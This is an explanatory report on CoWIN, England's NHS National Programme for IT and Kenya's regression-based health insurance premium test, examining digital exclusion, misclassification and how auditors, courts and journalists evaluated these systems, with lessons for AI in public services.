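# Lessons from national digital health rollouts for AI in public services

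## CoWIN, the NHS National Programme for IT and AI in public services

A national digital health rollout introduces a shared computer system for some part of health care, such as appointments, patient records or insurance, across a whole country. India's vaccination platform CoWIN and England's National Programme for IT are two of the largest on record. Although neither was an AI system, both are relevant to AI because governments are now adding it to the same kinds of service, and because many of the problems in these rollouts arose from contracts, eligibility rules and complaint channels, which services that use AI also need.

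### CoWIN

CoWIN (COVID-19 Vaccine Intelligence Network) is the Indian government's platform for COVID-19 vaccination. Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched it with the vaccination campaign on 16 January 2021. A case study by Exemplars in Global Health, a research programme that works with the Gates Foundation, describes how the platform worked. District officials confirmed the vaccine batches they had received. People registered with their name, date of birth, gender and photo identification, then chose a centre and a time. At the centre, one worker checked the person's identity and another recorded the injection. The platform then issued a certificate with a scannable code and, where needed, a reminder for the second dose. Staff could also report adverse reactions.

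India's health ministry owned CoWIN. An expert group with members from 19 ministries set vaccination policy from August 2020. A smaller body, the Empowered Group on Vaccine Administration for COVID-19, oversaw the technology, led by the chief executive of the National Health Authority, which runs India's digital health programme. The United Nations Development Programme gave technical support, as its digital health specialist Manish Pant explained in *India's fight against pandemic aided by successful CoWIN app* (2022).

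CoWIN's builders could draw on older systems, chiefly eVIN, a network that had tracked stocks of routine vaccines since 2015. According to Chandorkar and Sudhir, in *Braving a Viral Storm*, an early attempt to bring in technology firms and startups did not produce a system fit for the whole country, and the ministry judged that a repurposed eVIN could serve the first group, about 30 million health and frontline workers. Exemplars dates full-scale development to 8 January 2021, eight days before launch, but Agarwal and Noda (2023), in *How India is using tech to reshape health care*, say the whole job took under three months. Agarwal was a senior health ministry official and Noda headed UNDP in India.

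CoWIN handled the volume of a national vaccination campaign. The Ministry of Health and Family Welfare's *COVID-19 Vaccination Update* (2022) put the national total at 2.006 billion doses on 19 July 2022, day 550 of the campaign, and dpi.global, a website on digital public infrastructure, gives later totals of more than 2.2 billion doses and 1.1 billion registrations. Nobody seems to know how many more people got vaccinated because of CoWIN. The Exemplars case study, which the National Health Authority helped to prepare and review, acknowledges that no formal impact evaluation exists. It also notes that relatives, charities and other helpers made many of the registrations, so a registration does not show that the person could use the system. The authority's chief executive wrote in MyGov's *The CoWIN story started with the pandemic* (2022) that the platform never held up the vaccination drive.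 Researchers outside government have been more critical, and *CoWIN twitter dataset* (Mittal and Umamaheswaran, 2025) describes the platform as beset with technical and functional glitches.

The health ministry built U-WIN, CoWIN's successor, to register pregnant women and children for routine immunisation. By November 2026 families could also use it to book vaccination against HPV, the virus behind most cervical cancers, according to Patrika's *देश में HPV Vaccination का आंकड़ा 1 करोड़ पार* (2026). *When policy hinders universal health care* (2026), a Hindustan Times opinion piece from the same month, describes an immunisation portal that accepts only 14-year-olds for that vaccine, which leaves those aged 15 and 16 without it.

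### The National Programme for IT

Ministers launched the National Programme for IT in June 2002 to change how the National Health Service (NHS) in England handled information. Until then, each hospital and practice had bought its own systems. The Department of Health thought the results were haphazard, so it chose strong central direction. NHS Connecting for Health, an agency of the Department, later ran the programme and managed the national contracts.

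The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, described the programme's three layers in its *Review of the final benefits statement* (2013). National infrastructure included a broadband network linking NHS sites and a secure email service. National applications let doctors book hospital appointments and send prescriptions electronically, and gave emergency staff a short summary of each patient's key details. Local services comprised a way to share X-rays and scans and, most ambitiously, a detailed electronic record of every patient's history that doctors in different places could open.

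In 2003–04 the Department signed five ten-year contracts for the detailed records, worth about £5 billion, with Accenture, BT, CSC and Fujitsu. The National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2006) records that officials completed all the main purchasing in under a year and paid suppliers only for systems that worked. They left most of the effort to win over NHS staff until after the contracts were signed.

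Two of the four suppliers had left by 2008. Accenture set aside $450 million for expected losses and handed its contracts to CSC. The Department ended Fujitsu's contract after a dispute over extra requirements. Fujitsu regarded them as new work that should be paid for separately, while the Department maintained that most were repairs needed to make the system fit for use. By the end of 2009 the Department had stopped trying to replace every hospital's software and was letting hospitals build on their existing systems.

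The outcome figures come mainly from the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for IT in the NHS* (2011). The programme's total cost was £11.4 billion, of which the NHS and the Department had spent £6.4 billion by 31 March 2011. By then, suppliers had installed care records systems in 19 acute trusts (the NHS bodies that run general hospitals), compared with 171 in the first contracts. Two of the 19 had their systems before the programme began.

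| NHS organisations | Systems in the first contracts | Systems in the contracts by March 2011 | Systems in place by March 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute trusts | 171 | 122 | 19 |
| Community health services | 152 | 131 | 95 |
| Mental health trusts | 58 | 56 | 21 |
| GP practices | 5,643 | 4,400 | 1,377 |
| Ambulance trusts | 11 | 6 | 6 |

Mergers between trusts explain some of the reduction in the contracts, but costs did not fall in proportion. In London the number of hospital systems roughly halved and the Department dropped more than 1,200 GP practices, yet it saved only £73 million out of £1,021 million. The auditors concluded that the £2.7 billion spent on care records had not been value for money. The Department disagreed, arguing that more than half of England's trusts had received systems and that suppliers were paid only after a trust confirmed its system worked. The Department's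 count of trusts may include 81 interim systems, which CSC installed where a trust could not wait and which fell short of what the Department had ordered.

Other parts of the programme went well. By April 2006 the broadband network had 14,130 connections, ahead of its target, and by 2011 both the network and the sharing of X-rays were nearly complete. Unlike network connections, which are much the same in every hospital, care records have to fit the way each hospital works. In 2009 the Department told Parliament that customising them for individual organisations had taken suppliers far more effort than it had expected.

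In September 2011 the government announced that it would split the programme into its separate parts. The Department later put costs to March 2012 at £7.3 billion and benefits at £3.7 billion. It forecast that over the systems' whole lives, benefits would total £10.7 billion and costs £9.8 billion. But about two-thirds of those benefits were still to come, and the Department had no comprehensive baseline from before launch to measure them against.

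### AI in public services at the end of 2026

"AI" in government covers tools with little in common. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written in May for the committees that oversee risk in public bodies, lists examples of the types that auditors had seen in use or under consideration. It does not show how common each type is.

Prediction and scoring tools estimate something about a person or case from data. Public bodies use them to flag claims that may be fraudulent and to pick out the health, tax or benefit cases that need a closer look. Kenya's Social Health Authority, which replaced the country's old hospital insurance fund under reforms that began in 2023, requires people outside formal employment to pay 2.75% of their income for public health insurance. Few of them have income records, so the authority uses a proxy means test, which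 estimates a household's income or consumption from 43 visible traits, including the material of the roof, according to Lighthouse Reports' *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*.

Image-reading tools match faces at passport gates and help doctors interpret medical scans. Document-processing tools copy details from an application form into a case file or compare two documents for discrepancies. Chat assistants and text generators draft emails, summarise long documents and write up meetings. The guide's examples of these are mostly tools for officials, such as Microsoft's Copilot, the main approved AI tool in UK central government, though the same technology can answer questions from the public.

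Agents are systems that take a goal and carry out a series of steps towards it, using other software. The guide has no separate entry for them. The closest is its entry on coding assistants, which gives as one example Claude Code, a tool from the AI company Anthropic that can work through a programming task by itself. The guide also warns that outsiders can use automated tools to flood a public body with online submissions, some legitimate and some fraudulent, so agents can affect a service that has never bought one.

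Many of the newer tools run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which many different services are built. A public body can rent such a model through a cloud provider. It may also acquire one unintentionally, since software companies now put AI into ordinary office products, sometimes in the background, where users do not notice it. Kenya's scoring model, by contrast, is a linear regression, a weighted sum of the answers to a questionnaire, and the authority used it for one task.

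### How evaluators examined these systems

Most of the evidence on these rollouts comes from auditors, academics, courts and journalists, who have different powers and ask different questions.

Public auditors can demand papers and interviews from inside government, which lets them test official claims. For its 2011 report on the National Programme, the National Audit Office drew on departmental documents, interviewed officials and contractors, and visited three hospital trusts. The Department reported that 91% of the hospital system for London and the South had been proven to work, but the auditors pointed out that the Department counted a module as finished once a single ward or unit in one organisation had it. Audits are strongest on money and deliveries. In this case the auditors did not try to measure benefits to patients or gather the views of NHS staff, and even on deliveries they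 could not always reconcile the suppliers' figures with the Department's.

Academic studies look more closely at the people who use a service. A mixed-method study combines counts, such as survey answers or usage logs, with interviews and observation to find out how common a problem is and how it comes about. Other academic work on CoWIN uses one method at a time. In a survey, *Perception of Availability, Accessibility, and Affordability of COVID-19 Vaccines and Hesitancy*, 31% of the respondents from primary health centres did not know how to enrol for vaccination. Mittal and Umamaheswaran collected 635,000 tweets that mentioned CoWIN in 2021 but analysed only those in English, which surely leaves out most of the people who had the greatest difficulty getting online. Bangla, Kapoor and Jeer (2026), in *Toward equitable digital health*, reviewed 22 publications and policy documents and concluded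 that CoWIN had shut out many older and rural people, though they rely on a single earlier source for that finding.

A court can review whether a policy is lawful and order the government to respond. The Supreme Court of India (2021) did this on 31 May 2021, one month after the government opened vaccination to people aged 18 to 44 and at first required them to book online. The judges considered whether the policy was reasonable, whether it was arbitrary and whether it protected the right to life, but they declined to choose between policies that might each work. They gave the government two weeks to respond in writing to all their concerns. Such a ruling comes early enough to change a rollout in progress, but it relies on the statistics available at the time.

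Journalists have no such powers and must get evidence in other ways. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent more than ten months investigating Kenya's insurance premiums with Africa Uncensored and the Guardian. The Social Health Authority released the model's formula and list of variables only after Kenya's Ombudsman stepped in, and it withheld the weights. The reporters therefore rebuilt the model from the government survey behind it, fitting it to 80% of the households and testing its predictions on the rest. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) explains that academics at three universities reviewed the replica. It may still differ from the real model, since the authority could have made adjustments it did not disclose.

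### Four failure modes

Four failure modes, or recurring ways in which a system goes wrong, appear repeatedly in these evaluations.

*Exclusion* happens when an eligible person cannot reach a service or complete its steps (access exclusion), or when they reach it but the system wrongly decides what they are entitled to or must pay (classification exclusion).

A *single point of failure* is a component whose failure stops the whole service because nothing independent can replace it.

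*Function creep* happens when a system or its data comes to be used beyond the agreed purpose without a new decision that people can challenge.

A *weak feedback loop* is one where nobody notices evidence of harm, the evidence never reaches someone with the power to act, it leads to no change, or nobody checks whether the change worked.

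## People who could not reach the service

In a vaccination campaign, access exclusion is easy to confuse with two other reasons people remain unvaccinated. Some people refuse the vaccine or are hesitant and keep putting it off. Others want it and can book, but the centre has run out of doses. Better information may persuade a hesitant person and a new delivery ends a shortage, but neither helps someone who cannot log in.

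*Perception of Availability, Accessibility, and Affordability of COVID-19 Vaccines and Hesitancy* reports a survey of 575 patients at one charitable hospital between September 2021 and February 2022, which gives a rough idea of how these reasons divide. Of the 110 patients who were unvaccinated, 42 said they were unlikely to get the vaccine, 36 had problems with access and 32 had problems with supply. Those with access problems complained mostly of long waits and too few centres nearby, so access problems are not always digital. The sample is small, and hospital patients with an average age of 53 are not typical of India's population.

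Bangla and colleagues divide digital exclusion into eight types. They use "access exclusion" only for a missing device, connection or platform, and put skills, disability, cost and language under separate headings. Any of these can stop a willing person from completing a booking. Their "motivation exclusion", for people who lack interest or trust, is closer to hesitancy.

### Registering on CoWIN

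In spring 2021 a person booking online needed a device, a connection, a code sent by text message, an identity document, enough English to follow the site and a free slot. Nobody seems to have counted how many people gave up at each step, but the surveys show who was likely to have trouble at each one.

People could register on the CoWIN website or through two government apps, Aarogya Setu and Umang, all of which required a smartphone or another device with internet access. Pande, Schaner and Moore (2021), in *Who is being excluded by India's vaccination strategy?*, analysed a 2018 survey of nearly 50,000 people across India. More than three-quarters had access to a phone, but only 17% had a smartphone. The gap by education was even wider than the gap by sex, and about 70% of adults were in the least educated group. Tiwari (2021), in *India's Vaccination Policy Is Leaving Behind Women, Poorest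 Indians*, compiled later figures from the mobile industry body GSMA and the National Family Health Survey.

| Measure | Group with more access | Group with less access | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a smartphone (2018) | Men: 24% | Women: under 10% | Pande and colleagues |
| Owns a smartphone (2018) | Post-secondary education: about 60% | Less than secondary education: 7% | Pande and colleagues |
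| Owns a smartphone (2020 report) | Men: 37% | Women: 14% | Tiwari |
| Has ever used the internet (published December 2020) | Urban men: 73% | Rural women: 34% | Tiwari |
| Household has internet access (2017–18) | Urban: 42% | Rural: 15% | Supreme Court of India |

These figures all predate the rollout, and access was growing quickly. *Lessons from Digital India for the Right to Internet Access* (2022) reports that close to 60% of India had internet access by March 2022, but it puts internet use at 57.1% among men and 33.3% among women.

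People who had a phone could still lack mobile coverage, electricity or money for data. Rohit Sharma, writing on the London School of Economics' South Asia blog in June 2021, cited a government report that 55,000 villages lacked proper mobile coverage and a rural survey in which 20% of households had electricity for eight hours a day or less. The cheapest data plan cost 49 rupees for 28 days, which the telecom regulator put at 4–5% of the monthly income of someone below the poverty line.

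CoWIN then sent a one-time password to the phone, and the user had to enter it before it expired, which made it hard to have someone else register for them. Pande and her colleagues describe Asha, a young migrant worker in Delhi who could not read and was too young to register in person. She went twice a day to the home of a literate couple, who helped her use the site on her own phone until she had registered. One account could register at most four people, so a larger family needed a second one. In the hospital survey, 140 of the 465 vaccinated patients (30.1%) had had trouble registering. Most blamed servers, software or the connection, while others had waited for a late password or had not linked their phone to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity number. The figure covers only people who were vaccinated, so it leaves out anyone who gave up.

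The government accepted seven kinds of photo document as identification. On 23 April 2021 it told district officials to bulk-register groups that had none of these, such as homeless people. Judges of the Supreme Court of India later pointed out that some people would be reluctant to approach a state authority to register, and asked whether centres could accept a person's own statement of their age.

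They also asked when CoWIN would be available in regional languages. By July 2022 it was available in English and 11 other languages, according to TechNet-21's *India* (2022), a case study drawn largely from official sources.

The judges listed further obstacles for blind and partially sighted users. The CAPTCHA had no audio version, the site did not work with a keyboard alone, and users could find out how many slots were free but not on which day. The site could also log people out before they had finished. In a survey that Sharma cites, 86% of disabled respondents did not know how to use the technology and 61% could not afford a new smartphone.

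### Online booking while doses were scarce

The last step, finding a slot, was the hardest in May 2021. When people over 60, and those aged 45 to 59 with certain illnesses, became eligible in March, India's Health Ministry told them that they did not have to register online and that centres kept a limited number of places each day for people who registered on the spot. But from 1 May, CoWIN was a digital-only service for people aged 18 to 44, who could book only online.

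Officials quoted in The Hitavada's *Registration on CoWIN web portal must for those between 18 and 45* (2021) said registration was required to control crowds, a serious concern in the middle of India's second wave of infections. TechNet-21 acknowledges that walk-ins often led to overcrowding at vaccination centres, which may have spread the virus.

But there were far too few doses. Lawyers assisting the Supreme Court estimated that the 18–44 group, about 590 million people, needed some 1.22 billion doses, while India's two existing manufacturers could make fewer than 100 million a month. About 13.7 million people registered in the first eight hours. CoWIN booked appointments on a first-come, first-served basis, and the lawyers noted that it could not give priority to people with illnesses or disabilities.

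Doses were scarce, so a person who took a week to find help with the website had to compete for every slot with people who had faster connections and could check the site all day. Slots went in seconds or minutes, so in practice the booking rule determined the order of vaccination and favoured people who were good at using the internet. If doses had been plentiful, the person who needed help would have been vaccinated about a week late.

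Some people were much better than others at finding vaccine slots on CoWIN, India's booking platform. The Federal's *How the tyranny of digital access is playing out for vaccine seekers* describes how Berty Thomas, an investment banker in Chennai who wrote software as a hobby, used an interface that let outside programs read CoWIN's data on free slots. He took three hours to write a script that picked out centres with places for his age group, and the next day he booked for his wife and himself. He then sent automatic alerts to Telegram groups, which gained a million followers in ten days. Other developers checked for slots every five to ten seconds, and some wrote scripts that also made the bookings.

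The government responded by delaying slot data by 30 minutes, limiting each internet address to 100 requests every five minutes and adding a four-digit security code to bookings. One technician told The Federal that people could still get around these measures. Thomas argued that he had only made public information easier to see and that it was the government's job to set limits. This is a reasonable defence of the alerts, which helped many people who could not code, but not of the booking scripts. The alerts also reached only people with a smartphone and a good connection.

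People in cities also began booking slots in the countryside. Some travelled from Bengaluru to Mysuru, about 150 km away. Local people who were used to walking in resented the visitors, and the visitors asked why anyone without a booking was getting a dose.

### The Supreme Court and the return of walk-ins

The Supreme Court had opened a case on the pandemic on its own initiative in April 2021 and had already asked about people without internet access. The government replied that one person could register four people on the same mobile number, and that those without a device could ask family, friends or charities for help. It also pointed to Common Service Centres, village offices where staff help people use government websites. It would not allow walk-ins for younger adults while doses were short, but said it might reconsider when there were more.

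The judges doubted that service centres or help from friends would solve the problem. At the hearing on 31 May, Justice Chandrachud asked how people in rural areas could realistically register, and mentioned that the court's own law clerks had tried, according to LiveLaw's *Supreme Court Hearing On Suo Motu COVID Case* (2021). The written order cited official figures showing that more than 12,000 of India's 253,134 village councils had no service centre. It added that people might have to visit a centre repeatedly in the hope of a slot, which would only move the crowds there. It also noted that friends might not be able to help, since even people comfortable with computers were struggling to find slots.

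In the order, the judges concluded that a policy relying entirely on a website could not achieve universal vaccination and that marginalised people "would bear the brunt". They did not strike down the booking rule. The part of the vaccination policy they called "arbitrary and irrational", on a first view, was making people aged 18 to 44 pay for doses that older groups had received free. They asked the government to consider setting aside certain centres, or a daily quota at each centre, for people who had not booked. They also asked for an accessibility audit and for separate vaccination rates for rural and urban areas.

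The government had already begun to relax the rule. On 24 May it allowed on-site registration for the 18–44 group, but only at government centres, with the state's agreement, and for doses left over from missed appointments. In its announcement, which NDTV reported, the ministry conceded that people without internet or phones "may still have limited access for vaccination". On 8 June, eight days after the order, a briefing published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2021) stated that on-site registration would be available at all government and private centres. A week later, Deccan Herald's *Co-WIN registration for Covid-19 vaccine not mandatory, clarifies Centre* reported the health ministry's announcement that any adult could walk in. DNA's *Not mandatory to register online on CoWin for COVID vaccination* adds that community health workers were also bringing people in.

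The strictest version of the rule lasted a little over three weeks, and a looser version lasted about two or three weeks more. The court's order probably helped end the rule, although the press and opposition parties were also pushing for changes to the vaccination policy. It is less clear how quickly practice changed. On 21 July, Pande and her colleagues still described on-site registration as open only to people aged 45 and over, so either their account was out of date or the new rule had not reached every centre.

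Walk-in registration let people get the same service when the digital route did not work for them. A health worker entered their details, and where there was no internet, the vaccinator kept a paper record and typed it in the next day. However, older people who registered on site still needed a phone number.

### How much of the exclusion lasted

Supporters of CoWIN can point out that most people eventually got vaccinated. TechNet-21 concludes that the government's measures made vaccination equitable and minimised any digital divide. *Vaccination coverage against COVID-19 among rural population in Haryana, India* (Senjam, Manna and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for this view. In January and February 2023, the researchers went door to door in Jhajjar, a mostly rural district near Delhi, and interviewed 2,954 of the 3,700 adults on their list. Of these, 98.2% had received at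 least one dose and 94.8% had received two. The two-dose rate was 95.6% for men and 94.3% for women, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Education still made some difference. Among graduates, 20 of 606 (3.3%) had missed at least one dose, compared with 25 of 427 illiterate people (5.9%). The paper describes graduates as 2.31 times more likely to be vaccinated than illiterate people, but this is an odds ratio, not a ratio of vaccination rates. The odds of being fully vaccinated were 586 to 20 for graduates, or about 29 to 1, and 402 to 25 for illiterate people, or about 16 to 1. The ratio between these odds is about 1.8, and adjusting for age and other characteristics raises this ratio to 2.31, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.05 to 5.08.

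The gaps were larger for people with severe disabilities. Only 22 of the 28 people with severe difficulty washing or dressing had received two doses, as had 66 of the 77 with severe difficulty walking. These differences were no longer statistically significant after adjustment, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect.

The national dashboard shows similar but somewhat lower coverage. On 12 September 2023 it showed two-dose coverage of 87.81% and at-least-one-dose coverage of 94.77%. These figures include children from the age of 12. The dashboard counted doses given, so it does not show how many people tried and failed to book.

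For most people in places like Jhajjar, any exclusion seems to have been temporary. But the district may be unusually favourable. The researchers chose it for convenience, Haryana is one of India's richer states, and the district has a national COVID-19 hospital. People reported their own vaccination status because many vaccinated people in a pilot did not have the certificate, which the authorities issued electronically.

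High final coverage is also weak evidence that online booking itself worked, because TechNet-21 reports that a large proportion of vaccinations, especially in rural areas, were walk-ins. The system that reached this coverage had a fallback route, so the result supports how the government ran the campaign from June 2021 but gives little support to the rule it had in May.

A delay could also be dangerous. *Can Self-Administered Rapid Antigen Tests (RATs) Help Rural India?* (Vicziany and Hardikar, 2022) reports that COVID-19 was India's leading cause of death in the week before 5 May 2021. The Supreme Court noted that people aged 18 to 44 were also falling seriously ill and dying. The 2023 figures do not distinguish someone who had to wait until August for a dose from someone who got one in May.

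There is no good estimate of how much of the delay CoWIN caused. By 5 June 2021, 98.3 million men and 84.4 million women had received at least one dose, but many of them were over 45 and could have walked in. Tiwari's reporting suggests other causes. A health worker in one village said that women needed a male relative to go with them, could not spare the time from housework, and worried that nobody would look after the home if they had side effects.

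Comparing states does not settle the question either. Choudhary, Choudhary and Pervez (2023), in *COVID-19 Vaccination and Gaps in India*, found higher coverage in states where more men used the internet but lower coverage where more women did. Women's internet access seems unlikely to reduce vaccination. More likely, the states differed in ways the model did not account for.

Comparing people just above and below the age limit would not isolate the effect of the website either. In May 2021 a person of 45 could walk in and a person of 44 could not, but the two age groups also got their doses through different supply channels and under different pricing rules. No published study appears to have separated the website's effect from those of shortages, hesitancy, travel and family circumstances.

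### Fingerprint checks for food rations in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system, which supplies subsidised grain to poor households through ration shops, provides a cleaner test of how a digital step affects people entitled to a service. The state of Jharkhand began requiring households to pass a fingerprint check against Aadhaar before collecting their grain, partly to stop shops from diverting grain and recording it as sold.

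Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied the change with a randomised experiment covering about 15 million beneficiaries. They compared areas randomly chosen to introduce the checks first with areas still waiting, so differences between the two could be attributed to the checks rather than to wealth, distance or local attitudes.

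The fingerprint checks alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. The average household received about as much as before, with slightly more trouble, but households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card received about 10% less.

The state then used the fingerprint records to work out how much grain each shop should still have, and cut new deliveries accordingly. The evidence on this stage comes from a natural experiment, a comparison that the policy happened to create, and is weaker than the randomised evidence. Corruption fell, but genuine beneficiaries also received less. Over the whole course of the reforms, between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their rations at some point.

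Drèze and several co-authors argued in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that the researchers' public summaries of these results were misleading. They thought the second stage was too short-lived to change the overall picture of "pain without gain". Muralidharan and his co-authors defended their interpretation. The two sides disagree mainly about how much weight to give a temporary fall in corruption, and both accept that people entitled to grain went without it.

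The experiment tested an identity check on people who were already on the ration list, so it cannot show how many people CoWIN's registration process kept out. It does show that a digital step can by itself exclude people, even from a programme they know and want to use. It also shows that averages can hide harm, because an official who looked only at the average household after the first stage would have seen almost none.

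### AI as the entry point to a service

When a public body puts an AI chat assistant in front of a service, or uses an AI tool to decide how urgently each person needs attention, it adds a step that everyone must complete. Whether this excludes more or fewer people depends largely on what the step replaces and whether people can reach the service another way.

The case for AI is strongest for steps that depend on reading and language. Asha had a phone and wanted the vaccine, but she could not use a written website. A voice assistant that spoke her language could have asked for her details and filled in the form at any hour, without a helpful couple nearby. If it worked over an ordinary call, she would not have needed a smartphone. Pande and her colleagues estimated that 38% of Indians had a basic phone and some digital skills, and they found in their own research that automated calls were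 effective for contacting poor households with little education. This finding only partly supports using a voice assistant, because reaching people by phone is easier than holding a conversation that ends in a correct booking.

People would still need a phone to use a voice assistant, and many Indian families share one smartphone controlled by the male head of the household. A woman using it might have to discuss her health in front of him. The service would still have to check who the caller was, so the problems with late passwords and unlinked identity numbers could return. If the assistant understood some dialects or some disabled people's speech poorly, those users would face an obstacle that the written form did not have. CoWIN's experience suggests that adding another digital channel does not in itself provide a fallback. TechNet-21 mentions that people could book by WhatsApp message,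 which was simpler than using the website but still required a phone with WhatsApp.

There is little direct evidence on AI in this role. The closest parallel from the pandemic is CoviSelf, India's first approved home test for COVID-19, which the manufacturer sold with what it called an "AI-powered" app. Vicziany and Hardikar examined its instruction leaflet, which told users to download the app before they began, enter personal details, photograph the test card and wait while the app "analysed" the result. But the card itself showed the result within 15 minutes, without the app. The leaflet did not explain that the photograph mainly served to send the result to a government database.

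The test kit's leaflet made an optional app look compulsory, so a villager without a smartphone could reasonably have concluded that the test was useless to them. In 2019, India had about 550 million feature phones, which have a few internet functions but generally cannot install apps, and about 450 million smartphones. Vicziany and Hardikar concluded that the tests would suit villages better if they were free and had no app. They relied on documents and their earlier research in villages, and had not yet watched anyone there use the kit.

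In 2021, searching for vaccine slots automatically took some programming skill. An AI agent can now do much the same for people who cannot code, which spreads the advantage more widely but also increases the number of automated requests for the same few appointments. People without an agent would be at the same disadvantage as those who refreshed the CoWIN page by hand. Limits on requests may help, but they did not fully work in 2021, and they do not help people who are not online.

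A clinic using AI triage could address this more directly by reserving a share of each day's appointments for people who walk in or phone staff, much as the Supreme Court suggested for vaccination centres. Staff would have to judge urgency by the same standard for both groups, or people who did not use the chatbot might wait longer.

Pande and her colleagues proposed something similar for CoWIN, with paper tickets that would hold a person's place in line at the local clinic. They complained that the system was "digital only" for many people, though they had no objection to a digital register. After more than a decade of research on biometric checks in India, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar put built-in safeguards first among their five policy suggestions. For an AI entry point, that would mean opening the staffed route before launch and keeping it open even if most people seem happy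 with the assistant, because those who cannot use it will not appear in its records.

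## People whom a prediction wrongly classified

Classification exclusion occurs when a person registers successfully but loses out because the system misjudges their circumstances. It is harder to notice than a failed login because the person has an account, a result and perhaps a bill, so the service seems to have worked.

Proxy means tests provide some of the best evidence on wrong classification. Researchers can survey a sample of households in detail, work out how poor each one is, and compare that with the test's estimate. Each household then falls into one of four groups, depending on whether it is poor and whether the test classified it as poor.

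| | Test counts it as poor | Test counts it as not poor |
|---|---|---|
| Really poor | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Really not poor | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

The exclusion error rate is the share of poor households that the test misses. Lighthouse Reports defines the inclusion error rate as the share of households above the poverty line that the test counts as poor.

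Exclusion error rate = FN / (TP + FN)

Inclusion error rate = FP / (FP + TN)

Suppose 400 of 1,000 households are poor, and a test correctly classifies 244 of them as poor but also classifies 150 of the other 600 as poor. Its exclusion error rate is 156/400, or 39%, and its inclusion error rate is 150/600, or 25%. Many economists instead define inclusion error as the share of households classified as poor that are not poor, which here is 150/394, or 38%, so published inclusion error rates are not always comparable.

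Neither rate measures how far off an estimate was. This omission matters more in Kenya, where the estimate sets a price, than for a fixed grant, which a family either gets or does not.

### How Kenya calculates a premium

Margaret Grosh, an economist at the World Bank, helped formalise proxy means testing in the mid-1990s. Colombia, Pakistan and Mexico have built anti-poverty programmes on such tests, as Yamin notes in *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025). Those programmes use the tests to help decide who receives support, whereas Kenya uses one to decide how much people must pay. Kenya's test applies to nearly everyone without a payslip. The informal economy accounts for 83% of the workforce, according to Africa Uncensored's *SHA's flawed AI system overcharges those with least* (2026).

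The scheme still worked this way in November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), a guide by the fact-checking organisation Africa Check. Employers deduct 2.75% of a salaried worker's gross pay, with a minimum of 300 Kenyan shillings (KSh) a month, or about US$2.30. Other households pay 2.75% of their estimated income, with the same minimum.

The estimate comes from a 2021 national survey of about 17,000 households, which recorded what they owned and consumed. Economists often prefer consumption to income in such work because people tend to report their spending more accurately than their earnings. The model's designers fitted two linear regressions to the survey, one for urban households and one for rural ones. Each regression has its own weights for all 43 variables, so the number of rooms in a house, for example, might count for more in a town than in a rural area.

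The weighted sum is the model's estimate of the logarithm of the household's consumption per person. Using logarithms keeps a few very rich households from dominating the fit, and makes each trait raise or lower estimated consumption by a percentage rather than a fixed amount.

Each household fills in a questionnaire of about 30 questions on a phone, often with help from a community health volunteer. The questions cover details such as the type of toilet, the roof material and whether anyone owns a radio. The modellers calculate some variables from several answers, such as the proportion of working-age men and women in the household. The authority says it also tries to take values from government databases so that it does not have to rely on what people enter.

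The press calls this AI, while the authority calls it the Means Testing Instrument. It is machine learning in the sense that a computer finds the weights from data, but it is about the simplest kind. The method is linear regression, which statisticians have used for more than a century.

Africa Uncensored illustrates the calculation with a hypothetical couple, Kamau and Wanjiku, who have two children and grow maize in Murang'a County. They earn KSh11,000 a month. Owning a phone adds KSh2,970 to the estimate and having electricity adds KSh2,139, while an iron roof takes off KSh1,710 and a concrete floor KSh2,338. Each weight depends on what else is in the formula, so a single weight, such as the one for a concrete floor, may make little sense by itself. The estimate comes to KSh18,500. At 2.75%, the couple would owe about KSh509 a month instead of KSh303.

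### What the reconstruction found

Lighthouse Reports and its partners tested their rebuilt model on the fifth of the survey's households that they had held back.

The first measure was R², the share of the variation in consumption that a model accounts for. A model with an R² of 1 predicts every household's consumption perfectly, and one with an R² of 0 does no better than assigning every household the average. The urban regression reached 0.66 and the rural one 0.46, broadly what such tests achieve in other countries.

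The model's errors were largest for the poorest and richest households. It overestimated the consumption of 80% of the poorest households and estimated it correctly for 16%, while it underestimated the consumption of more than 60% of the richest. The model wrongly excluded 39% of the poorest 40% of households and more than half of the poorest quarter.

The model is clearly better than chance. Randomly labelling 40% of households as poor would miss 60% of poor households, and labelling 25% would miss 75%. The model also does not look unusually bad beside similar tests. A report for the Australian government's aid agency, which Lighthouse Reports cites, found exclusion error rates of 44% to 71% in four countries, and Yamin cites an average of 72% for basic proxy means tests in nine African countries. These rates can't be used to rank the tests, though, because they depend on where researchers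 draw the poverty line, and the poorest groups are the hardest to identify.

Poor households that resemble richer ones are most at risk of being misclassified. Households with electricity are less often poor, so the model tends to miss the poor families that have it. It also did worse for poor households with mostly female members, those whose head had finished secondary school, and those in richer counties. An elderly farmer and his wife surveyed in Murang'a drank rainwater and sometimes skipped meals. Their premium under the model would have been more than 2.5 times the correct amount, partly because they had a covered toilet and a radio and he had done a year of vocational training. The model also estimated a young farmhand's income in Meru County at nearly twice the real figure. She lived alone and walked four kilometres to work, but she had electricity, wooden walls and a high school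 education.

Even if the rebuilt model matched the real one exactly, the test would have limits. Trained interviewers collected the survey answers, but households that register describe themselves on a form, and some people may misreport what they own. The test households also came from the same 2021 survey as the households that trained the model, so the test could not detect any accuracy lost since then and probably overstates how accurate the real system is now.

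One other published estimate for Kenya is hard to rely on because the publisher withdrew the paper in May 2026 at its authors' request. *Social protection in Kenya* (Ng'ang'a and Khaoya, 2025) developed a proxy means test for the same purpose with lasso, a form of regression that drops the less useful variables. Its abstract gives an exclusion error rate of 25.9% for the poorest 40%, well below the 39% in the reconstruction, and only 2.7% for the poorest quarter.

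### Why regression overcharges the poor

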